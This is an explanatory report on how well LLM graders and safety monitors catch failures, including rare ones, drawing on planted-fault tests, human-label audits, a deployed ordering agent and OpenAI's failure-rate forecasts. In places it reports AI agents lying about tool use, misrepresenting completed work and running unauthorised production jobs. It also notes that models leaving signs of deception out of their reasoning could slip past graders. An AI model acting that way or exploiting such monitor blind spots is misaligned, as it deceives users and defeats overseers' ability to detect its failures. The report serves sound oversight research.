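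|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 64% | 52% | 14% | 2% |
| 1% | 14% | 52% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 52% | 0.15% | 2% |

The miss rates are the same in every row because the calculation assumes they are. No grader read a set of replies in which covert influence was rare. The calculation, which the team calls a stress test, shows how few flags would be correct if covert influence were rare, but it can't show whether graders become worse at recognising failures as they become rarer.

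As with medical tests, the error rates could well be different in real use, especially if real manipulation is subtler than these staged examples.

### What remains an inference

There is direct evidence that recall falls when harmful sentences are sparse within a long input, at least for small models. There is also direct evidence that the wording of the definition and the other cases in a prompt change verdicts. The claim that graders miss more failures when failures are rare across cases is still an inference, and the experiments with batches disagree on the direction of the effect.

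To test whether rarity makes a grader miss failures, a researcher could place the same failures in batches of 100 cases, with 50, 10 or 1 failures per batch, and compare how many the grader finds. The harmless cases would have to come from the same source in every batch, and the failures would have to appear equally often in each position. If recall fell as failures became rarer, rarity would be the likely cause. The researcher would also need to measure how often the grader flagged harmless cases, to tell whether it needed more evidence before flagging a case or had become worse at recognising failures.

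A grader that reads each case in a fresh prompt doesn't need this test. If its recall is lower in live traffic than on a benchmark, the developer should look for differences in the cases themselves, such as longer transcripts or a kind of harm that the prompt doesn't define.

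## Tests of graders against planted faults and human labels

To measure how many faults a grader misses, researchers need outputs whose true labels they know. They can plant faults in correct outputs or ask people to label unaltered model outputs.

Researchers who plant faults know the correct labels and can create as many failures of each kind as they need, but planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Human reviewers can label real outputs instead, though a sample of real outputs often contains few failures, and reviewers also make mistakes.

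### Paired discrimination

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the work of a simulated customer-support agent. A script handled each refund request correctly, with steps such as looking up the order and checking the customer's eligibility. Mohammadi then copied these runs and changed one step in each copy. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault. Four of the types, including skipping the eligibility check and refunding the wrong amount, left the agent's final reply unchanged.

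One grader, a model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the final reply, which were the same in the faulty and correct runs, so it couldn't have detected any of the faults in these four types. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each type, but it flagged the correct versions just as often, including 13 of the 17 correct runs that ended in a full-price refund. Its recall on a type of fault therefore depended on the kinds of request in which Mohammadi had planted that fault. On a newer version of the software that runs the model, the grader's recall with the same prompt was only 20% to 26%, and it again detected none of the faults.

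A measure called paired discrimination exposes this problem by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

Δ = (pairs with only the faulty run flagged − pairs with only the clean run flagged) / all pairs

Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs a grader flags minus the share of their clean versions it flags. A grader scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean ones, and 0 if its verdicts don't depend on the fault. If it flags 60 of 100 faulty runs and 55 of their clean versions, its recall is 0.60 but its paired discrimination is 0.05.

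Youden's J also subtracts a false-positive rate from recall, but it calculates that rate over all clean runs. This can mislead when most of the faults are in cases that the grader tends to flag even without a fault. Across the four fault types, the reply-only grader flagged just over 54% of the faults and 33% of all clean runs, which gives a J of about 0.2, but its paired discrimination was zero.

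When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Showing the steps and telling the model to check them both helped. A version that saw every step but was told to judge only the reply scored 0.69 instead of 1.

The step-checking grader was much worse at checking the reply itself. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented sentences to the end of a correct reply. The grader caught one, an apology that offered a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but made only one catch in the 42 runs that used the other three. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although the record contained no subscription. The grader went through all six steps and reported no fault, with a stated confidence of 92%.

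A smaller grader, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faults. It also flagged all 100 clean runs, so its high recall doesn't show that it could tell faulty runs from clean ones.

The step-checking grader raised no false flags in 100 clean runs, but that is too few runs to show how reliable its flags would be when failures are rare. Its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of real runs were faulty, the grader's precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the low end of that range would be about 2%.

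### Faults ranked by potential harm

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same design for agents that work with electronic patient records. From 162 tasks, Ghafouri built 193 correct runs and 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as ordering a drug for the wrong patient or multiplying a dose by ten. Written rules assigned every fault to one of four levels of potential harm. The highest level, which covers permanent harm and death, had only 12 faults: nine overdoses, two ignored laboratory results and one wrong clinical code.

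Six graders read the runs with different amounts of evidence. The table shows their average results when their instructions were to examine each step:

| What the grader read | Most harmful faults missed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Task and final answer | 21% | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 0% | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 3% | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 6% | 6% |

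The top row overstates how well the graders detected faults. They flagged 79% of the most harmful faults but could not see any of them, because all 12 were of types that left the final answer unchanged. When the graders could see the agent's actions, they detected many faults but still flagged 39% of the clean runs. Adding the record system's responses removed most of those false flags, because the graders could then check whether an order was justified.

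With all the evidence, five of the six graders caught all 12 of the most harmful faults. The sixth, MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, missed four of the nine overdoses. Gemma 3, the general-purpose model of the same size, missed none.

These figures are very uncertain. MedGemma's miss rate was 33%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 67%. Ghafouri's interval for each of the other graders runs from 0% to 0% because it was calculated by resampling the observed results, which contained no misses. A standard binomial interval for no misses in 12 runs extends to about 26%. Even that may be too narrow, since nine of the 12 faults were very similar.

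The graders caught the most harmful faults more often than the rest, probably because most of these were overdoses, and the graders caught dose errors fairly easily. They did worst when the agent reported a clinical value that contradicted the patient's record. On average, each grader caught 49% of these faults, and a majority vote of the six caught only 35%. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 verdicts of "safe". In nine of them, the grader noted that the value contradicted the record but didn't treat this as a reason to flag the run.

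The study shows that a grader can miss one kind of severe fault while doing well overall. MedGemma flagged 78% of all the faults and only 3% of the clean runs. The study can't show how often graders would miss dangerous errors in a hospital, because no clinician reviewed the harm levels, the record system was simulated, and scripts rather than agents produced 32 of the 34 correct runs with medication orders.

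### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Mohammadi also examined faults that an agent made on its own. The 14-billion-parameter model handled 60 support requests, and a rule-based checker found problems in 13 of them, all cases where the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking grader caught 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if it had resolved the matter, a pattern that did not appear among the planted faults.

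The test was small, one model served as both agent and grader, and the checker couldn't recognise two of the six fault types. It still suggests that measured recall on planted faults can be far too high. *Catching One in Five* (2026) instead compares a grader's judgments of deployed transaction agents with those of human reviewers.

Researchers can make planted faults more realistic by inserting them into real work. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), a language model inserted failures into real coding sessions, and a filter removed implausible results. The failures included exposed passwords, unauthorised deletions and ignored instructions. Sixteen models then scored 2,904 runs for severity on a scale from 1 to 10. The rubric given to each model named the kind of failure to look for, which usually makes grading easier.

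Some models gave consistently higher scores than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score severely, while Claude models often identified a violation and then discounted it, especially if the work seemed local or internal. Two of Apollo's examples show how these differences affect verdicts. In one, an agent assigned to fix a bug also ran a full production process and changed live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token that was public by design.

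| | Unauthorised production run | Public website token |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

If runs were flagged at a score of 7 or more, GPT-5.5 would flag both runs and the other three models would flag neither. Lowering the threshold to 4 would give the right verdicts with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.8, because both ranked the runs correctly. No threshold could separate the runs for GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6, which gave both runs the same score. Two runs are too few to rank the models, but over the whole test, Opus 4.8's ranking of the runs was the closest to the reference, with a correlation of 0.90.

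Averaging scores from different models improved accuracy more than asking one model several times, since repeating a question doesn't remove a model's bias. The best combinations used models from different companies. Models from the same company often made similar errors.

Apollo produced its reference scores through a longer process in which several models, knowing what the inserted failure was, scored and reviewed each run. Apollo's staff checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with the result in 99. But if all the models underrate some kind of failure, the reference scores probably underrate it too. The test also contained only 45 runs at the highest severity, because catastrophic failures are hard to insert believably.

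### Human labels that expose missed failures

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with the majority label of three people on 596 model responses to harmful requests. One grader was a classifier trained for HarmBench, a benchmark of such requests. The other three were small general-purpose models given a short grading prompt.

| Grader | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
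|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 57% |

The published figures imply that about 270 of the responses were harmful, and Qwen2.5-3B found 16 of them. Its accuracy was barely higher than the 55% that a grader would get by flagging nothing. Anyone who checked only the responses that the two Qwen models flagged would have judged the models very reliable, as with Llama Guard 3 on ATBench.

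This is good evidence that a prompted grader can miss most failures, but it doesn't show that trained classifiers are better in general. Gao didn't tune the prompts or test any large models. The responses also came from the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate their own classifier.

The HarmBench classifier missed a much larger share of harmful responses in another test. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight graders on 1,040 responses from two Llama models, of which a human reviewer had labelled 48 as harmful. The classifier missed 21 of the 48 and wrongly flagged six harmless responses. Its recall was 56%, down from 97% in Gao's test, but its accuracy was 97.4%, up from 90.1%, because 95% of the responses were harmless and it rarely flagged those.

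The classifier reads each response separately, so rarity did not necessarily cause the extra misses. The kind of failure mattered more. The classifier missed 16 harmful responses from one of the two Llama models, and 14 of those answered requests for misinformation such as fake news and fake reviews.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) reports a much smaller pilot with a similar gap between agreement and recall. A grader labelled 54 outputs for safety risk and agreed with the human label on 72% of them. Reynolds had labelled 11 of the outputs as risky, and the grader gave none of these the same label. A grader that always answered "no risk" would have agreed with the human label on 80% of the outputs.

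That result may sound worse than it was, because it counts only exact matches. Reynolds reports a kappa of 0.14, but it would have been negative if the grader had called all 11 outputs safe. The grader must therefore have given some of the 11 an incorrect label other than "no risk".

The pilot is weak evidence in other ways too. The 54 outputs came from only 18 test items, Reynolds both wrote the items and labelled the outputs, and the grader scored 18 outputs that it had generated itself. The grader was also given a description of the expected behaviour, which should have helped it.

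Reynolds repeated the grading with three models, with and without that description. One result shows how a grader can improve its agreement with human labels by ignoring an uncommon class. Mistral Small matched 78% of the human labels for task completion, more than any other grader, but it never used the label "partial success", which Reynolds had given to 11 of the 54 outputs.

### Human labels that expose false flags

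Other audits found graders that missed almost nothing but flagged too much. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, a person checked the verdicts of the grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 855 pairs of replies from agents with and without memory. The grader had near-perfect recall but precision as low as 0.50.

About half of the grader's 159 disagreements with the reviewer arose because it treated normal office procedure as a violation. In another 31 cases, it cited information that the reply didn't contain. In 26, it reported a leak of another person's data when the reply had given someone their own data. For example, it flagged a reply that told a student about his progress towards graduation.

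For replies that agents wrote with memory available, the grader's precision was 90% on real emails from the energy company Enron but 47% on invented emails to a university registrar. Recall was at least 96% on both.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger audit, with 6,642 human labels on responses to harmful requests. The StrongREJECT grader had flagged all of these responses, but according to the published counts, people judged only 1,437 of them harmful, so its precision on this sample was 22%.

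The audit can't show how many failures StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it didn't flag. The team argued that almost all of those responses were harmless and that reading them would have used up its budget. The same trade-off creates verification bias in medical studies.

The team then tested four other graders, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. On average, the graders were right only slightly more often than chance. Changing the threshold hardly helped. One grader's AUROC on one model's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5.

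The graders would probably do better on ordinary outputs, because every harmless response in this test had already misled one grader. The results still matter to a developer who wants a second grader to check the first one's flags, since the second grader would be given this kind of material.

### What decides the direction of error

Wan and colleagues give the clearest comparison, because all eight graders read the same 1,040 responses:

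| Grader | Failures missed, of 48 | False flags, of 992 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale with criteria | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no with criteria | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no without criteria | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale without criteria | 16 | 16 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

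Some of the differences come from the rubric, which for a trained classifier includes the categories it has learned. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation. The search for refusal phrases counted any response without one as harmful, so it flagged obvious jokes.

Human reviewers also apply a rubric. Wan's reviewer counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly do harm, whereas the reviewers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled responses mainly by whether the model had complied. A grader could therefore give the same verdicts in both studies but seem to flag too much in one and too little in the other. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a case of this. Its human reviewers recorded far more safety events on telecom tasks than GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 did. On retail tasks, at least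 one comparison changed direction depending on which reviewer supplied the reference labels.

A grader's errors also depend on the evidence it is given. In Ghafouri's study, showing the grader the record system's responses cut false flags from 39% to 7%. OpenAI Moderation received each response without the request and sometimes flagged refusals for mentioning bombs. Of its 34 false flags on one model, 32 were on responses that contained a refusal phrase.

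Changing the threshold for flagging a response can turn overcounting into undercounting, even if the grader's scores stay the same. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5. In the version without criteria, flagging every score of at least 3 gave an apparent rate of 4.6%, which matched the true rate only because 16 false flags offset 16 missed failures. Flagging only the top score, as some papers do, cut the apparent rate to 1.3%, so the grader caught at most 14 of the 48 failures.

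Models differ even when the evidence and instructions are the same. In Ghafouri's test with full evidence, gpt-oss 20B flagged 71% of the faults and 1% of the clean runs, while gpt-oss 120B flagged 96% and 14%. Trained classifiers can differ much more. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of safety questions in Chinese, found that WildGuard wrongly flagged 3% of safe responses and had low recall, while PolyGuard wrongly flagged 69%.

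A developer therefore can't assume that a grader undercounts failures just because graders in a published test did. The developer also can't safely rely on a recall figure from another study, as the HarmBench classifier's results show. The developer needs to test the grader with its actual prompt, threshold and inputs, on outputs like those it will grade.

### How few failures the tests contain

A large validation sample can still hold very few failures of the kind that matters:

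| Test | Size | Failures available for measuring recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ghafouri, most harmful level | 416 faulty runs | 12 |
| Reynolds, safety risk | 54 outputs | 11 |
| Wan and colleagues | 1,040 responses | 48 |
| Apollo Research, highest severity | 2,904 runs | 45 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, inappropriate replies | 855 replies | 16 |

In the last row, the grader correctly labelled 12 of the 16 inappropriate replies, a recall of 75%. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval from about 51% to 90%, so the grader might miss half of such failures or only a tenth. If it had labelled 120 of 160 correctly, the interval would run from 68% to 81%. The other 839 replies show how often the grader raises false flags, but they do not narrow the interval for recall.

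The grader missed only 2 of the 177 violations in these replies when the question was whether a reply was unsafe. Its misses within categories add up to 21, so in most of those cases it recognised a failure but put it in a different category. These category errors wouldn't affect a count of all violations, but they would affect a count of inappropriate replies.

Many teams have too few failures to measure recall for each category. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) checked its grader against human labels on 200 responses and warns that most categories had too few examples for a reliable estimate. Combining the categories gives a narrower confidence interval, but common failures then dominate the result. A grader that catches all 95 failures of a common kind and misses all five of a rare kind still has 95% overall recall.

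## What deployed systems show

A grader in a deployed product checks only the conversations the system sends it, and its verdict has an effect only if a person or another program acts on it. A developer can therefore miss failures that its grader flagged. Evidence from deployed systems is also harder to interpret than results from a controlled test, because nobody knows in advance how many failures there are.

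### How an ordering agent's defects passed its release gate

*Catching One in Five* describes an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers product questions, and places the order after the customer confirms it. The team tested it with simulated conversations in English and Mandarin, in which the customer sent five to nine messages.

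A language model gave each conversation a pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate program, the release gate, then gave an overall pass or fail, which determined whether the conversation counted as a failure.

People read the same conversations in full, along with the agent's actions. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, and the gate caught two of them, according to the paper. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 separate defects, but the gate passed all 100.

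Even the two catches are doubtful. Based on the conversation numbering, the first batch appears to have been the first 31 of those 100, and the gate failed none of them. The two catches may instead have come from a log where the system automatically recorded low grader scores.

The gate missed the defects because it never read the grader's scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The grader, meanwhile, had often noticed something wrong. The team sorted its notes on 220 conversations by keyword:

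| What the note described | Notes | Filed under brand voice | Gate failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Order confirmation or other safeguards | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Contents of the cart | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Anything else | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 125 | 121 | 0 |

Of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the cart, the grader filed 113 under brand voice. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy before ordering. The grader had no category for allergies or safeguards, so it filed this case under brand voice too.

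### Failing to notice, classify or act

A failure can go unaddressed because the grader doesn't detect it, the grader puts it in the wrong category, or nothing acts on the verdict. The ordering agent's system had at least two of these faults.

The evidence is weakest on whether the grader notices defects. The team rated the grader worst at problems that span several messages, such as a customer who says "confirm my order" three turns after the agent proposed it. But the team gave ratings rather than counts, and most of the grader's notes described problems of this type. Nobody matched the notes to the 23 defects, so the share the grader noticed is unknown.

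The grader clearly failed at classification. Across all its batches, the team found 30 recurring problems. Half of them concerned the state of the order, safeguards, recovery from errors, or safety, and the grader had no category for any of these. A developer who counted its verdicts by category would have found no safety failures and a surprisingly large number of problems with tone.

In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not replied. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent replied and the grader wrote a note about quality.

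The remedy depends on the stage at which the system missed the failure. A better model, or one given the state of the cart before and after each message, might detect more failures. New categories would let the grader record what it detects. None of these changes would have affected the gate's verdicts, because the gate did not use the grader's output.

Connecting the grader's notes to the gate might produce false flags instead of missed failures. The grader wrote notes on 125 of the 220 conversations, so a gate that failed every conversation with a note would have failed 57% of them. Nobody checked how many of the notes were right, so it's unclear whether those failures would have been useful warnings or mostly false flags. The team proposes adding categories and connecting them to the gate, but has not tested either change.

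### How far the ordering-agent results go

The study covers one product and one brand, and the counts are small. The 95% interval is about 6% to 55% for two catches out of nine, and 0% to 14% for none out of 23. The simulated customers also produced more of the complicated situations that the gate handles badly than real customers would, so the team expects the gate to do relatively better on real traffic.

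One analyst compiled the list of 23 defects, and some of them might not be real. In another batch, reviewers suspected 147 problems, and a second check confirmed 85 of them and refuted 22. A similar error rate among the 23 would widen the interval for the gate's recall, but the observed recall would still be zero as long as at least one defect was real.

The analyst probably missed defects too, since human reviewers can miss many failures even when failures are fairly common. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, they agreed on 90% of them, with a kappa of 0.61. One flagged 15 conversations and the other nine, and eight of these were the same. The team judged that seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one person had missed. The person who flagged nine conversations had therefore found only eight or nine of the 15 defects the team ended up with.

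The case shows that a developer can record a failure rate of zero for reasons that have little to do with the grader's ability. Because the gate passed everything, no statistical correction of its verdicts could have recovered the true rate. The case is not evidence that rarity makes graders miss failures, since these defects were common compared with the failures that matter most in safety grading.

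### Signs of psychosis and mania among ChatGPT users

For rarer events, even the company running the system has only rough estimates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. These figures describe users' apparent distress, not failures by the model. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.01% would be 250,000.

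OpenAI says it has to trade some precision for recall, accepting some false positives to detect a useful share of the relevant conversations. It also warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably, and that later estimates may not be comparable with these.

The warning is justified. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, the measured rate would be 0.01% even if there were no relevant messages. If it made no false flags but caught only half of the relevant messages, a measured rate of 0.01% would mean a true rate of 0.02%. OpenAI's post doesn't give the error rates behind its estimates, so readers can't tell whether the estimates are more likely to be too high or too low.

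False flags can raise the share of users flagged more than the share of messages flagged. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and one flag is enough to count a user. It would wrongly count about 0.1% of people who sent 100 harmless messages in a week, more than the 0.07% OpenAI reported. A classifier therefore has to be very accurate before such a figure means much. The example doesn't show that OpenAI's figure is too high, since the company may use a stricter rule for counting users.

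Expert labels are uncertain as well. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 model replies in serious mental health situations. Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If each reply had a correct label, and clinicians made independent errors equally often in both directions, this agreement would mean each clinician was right about 82% to 87% of the time. A perfect grader would then appear wrong on 13% to 18% of replies when compared with a single clinician.

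The clinicians were rating the model's replies, not deciding whether a user showed signs of psychosis or mania, so their agreement doesn't directly measure the reliability of the 0.07% estimate. The replies also came from difficult conversations, where experts probably disagree more than usual.

OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired replies in challenging mental health conversations by 65% in live traffic. This estimate is easier to defend than the company's estimate of prevalence. If the grader missed the same share of failures before and after the update, and raised few false flags, the percentage would be right even though both counts were too low. But OpenAI used the same written guidelines to train the model and to track its performance. The model could have learned to avoid the failures that the guidelines describe without improving on others, in which case the reported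 improvement would be too large.

Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o, an older model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 65% figure is relative to an earlier version of GPT-5.

Williams and colleagues report that in March 2026, graders flagged 5.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for reinforcing or escalating delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Dividing this rate by the earlier estimate of 10 in 100,000 messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania would not show how often GPT-5.4 responded badly to such messages. The earlier estimate counts messages that suggest distress rather than failing replies, and it comes from a different period and a different measurement.

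### How well OpenAI forecasts failure rates

OpenAI's deployment simulation has an unreleased model write new replies to real conversations. The share of these replies that graders flag is the forecast. Williams and colleagues tested the method with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They used graders based on GPT-5 Thinking to look for 20 kinds of failure.

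For GPT-5.4, the team revised its forecasts after the model's release but fixed them before looking at the results. Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
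| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 combinations of category and release, most forecasts were within two to five times the measured rate. But the rate of calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, was 21 times the forecast. Forecasts and results had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but that partly reflects how widely the categories differ in frequency. A forecaster who knew only that fabricated facts are far more common than extremism would also get a high correlation.

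Differences between the simulated environment and the live product caused most of the largest errors. To measure this, the team also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations that real users had with GPT-5.4, so that only the environment differed from live use. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can improve the simulation more easily than predict how people will use a new model.

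The method did less well against a simple alternative, which assumes that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation gave a better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is an advantage because developers need a forecast most when the rate is about to change. But they don't know beforehand which rates will change, and if they use the simulation for every category, they have to accept its errors in those that stay the same.

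The simulation was better than OpenAI's hard test prompts at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Across the three releases it forecast, there were 13 cases in which the rate for a harmful-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the test prompts did so in seven. For a rare failure, the direction may be more useful than the rate, because the rate depends on very few flags. The forecast for extremism, 1.3 in 100,000, amounts to a handful of flagged replies in a sample of a few hundred thousand.

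Even rarer failures will usually be absent from the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. The study also left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from outside developers' applications, so its main results don't cover failures that occur mostly in those settings.

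The team also looked for new kinds of failure outside the 20 categories. It found none in GPT-5.4's live traffic, using a test designed to detect any new kind that occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations. This limit depends on the assumption that the audit will find every kind of failure that appears at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations sampled. The main support for this assumption is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour, so this is weak evidence that the audit would find a subtle failure that appeared ten times.

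### When one grader scores both forecast and result

OpenAI used the same graders on the simulated replies and on live traffic. This makes the two rates comparable, but they could agree closely even if the graders missed the same kinds of failures in both.

The algebra shows why. Let π₁ be the true failure rate in the simulation and π₂ the true rate after release. If a grader with recall r raises no false flags, the forecast is π₁r and the measured result is π₂r. Dividing one by the other gives

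π₁r / π₂r = π₁ / π₂

If a grader has the same recall in the simulation and in live use, recall cancels out. The forecast then gets the same score whether the grader catches 20% of failures or all of them.

False flags can make a bad forecast look good. Suppose the true rate is 100 failures per 100,000 replies in the simulation but 200 after release, so the forecast is too low by a factor of two. The running example's graders would give these results:

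| | Flags in simulation | Flags after release | Apparent error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect grader | 100 | 200 | 2× |
| Grader A | 1,079 | 1,158 | 1.07× |
| Grader B | 30 | 50 | 1.7× |
| Grader C | 0 | 0 | None |

Grader A raises about a thousand false flags in each set, which hide most of the difference. The forecast looks perfect with Grader C because that grader flags nothing.

OpenAI's comparison can still show whether the simulation reproduces what the graders would measure in live traffic. It can expose a poor simulation, as it did for calculator hacking. But a forecast that matches the measured rate isn't evidence that either is close to the true failure rate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate graders, and they used ones that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards.

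Scoring live traffic with a second model would catch some failures that the first misses, but perhaps not many if both models came from the same company, since Apollo Research found that such models often make similar errors. People have to read some of the unflagged replies to find failures that every grader misses.

The graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise some kinds of failure, such as when the model states something that its reasoning indicates it believes is false. If future models leave such signs out of their reasoning, the graders could miss more of these failures in both the simulation and live traffic. The forecast would still match the rate measured in live traffic, and the drop in both rates would look like an improvement in safety.

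### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether they could forecast failure rates in live traffic from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. People contributed these in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of the conversations. A grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting rates with estimates from live traffic.

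The WildChat forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of about three on average. In a direct comparison, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44 times with WildChat and 1.75 times with recent private conversations. A threefold error makes it hard to tell whether a failure occurs in 10 or 30 of every 100,000 replies, but it is small compared with the differences between categories, where some failures were thousands of times as common as others.

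The forecasts were much worse for failures connected with agents' work, such as misrepresenting what the model has completed. By one measure, errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains few conversations involving this kind of work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

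A sample of 100,000 replies can also miss rare failures. One flagged reply in that sample corresponds to a rate of 0.001%. A failure would have to occur in about 0.003% of all replies for the sample to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case, and the grader would still have to recognise it.

Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the test without showing that reasoning to the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for replies that concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An average across categories can therefore hide a large loss of information about one of them.

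In a separate comparison, Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that Anthropic's Petri toolbox had also tested, the two methods gave almost the same ranking. Petri uses invented scenarios designed to bring out serious misbehaviour, so the agreement might mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about serious failures. More cautiously, Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common faults, such as inventing facts, may determine both rankings, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare failures.

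The grader comes from OpenAI and might favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking. This reduces the concern that the ranking depends on one particular grader, but o3 could have the same bias towards OpenAI models.

### What developers and evaluators report about live monitoring

Published recall figures for live monitors are usually measured against a proxy for ground truth. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Anthropic's Claude assesses the safety of each conversation immediately after replying. For Claude Fable 5, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of those it marked as high priority. The false-positive rate was 1%.

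The 78% would be the monitor's true recall only if the stronger classifier found every harmful conversation and raised no false flags. Suppose the classifier's flags were all correct but it found only 70% of harmful conversations. The monitor would have caught 78% of those, or about 55% of all harmful conversations, plus an unknown number of the ones the classifier missed. The monitor's true recall could then be anywhere from about 55% to 85%.

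Zhang and colleagues report that since June the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This shows the value of running more than one monitor. It also shows that an existing monitor's flags do not capture all the harm, which is a reason for caution about using a classifier as the reference for measuring recall.

The published error rates are close to Grader A's, so if harmful conversations made up 0.1% of traffic, only about 7% of the monitor's flags would be correct. The true precision might be higher, since some of the conversations counted as false positives could be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

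In March 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic. The monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported independently, and others that they had not reported. Comparing the monitor with employee reports is a useful check, but employees are more likely to report failures that are easy to see, so the monitor's recall on their reports is probably higher than its recall on all failures.

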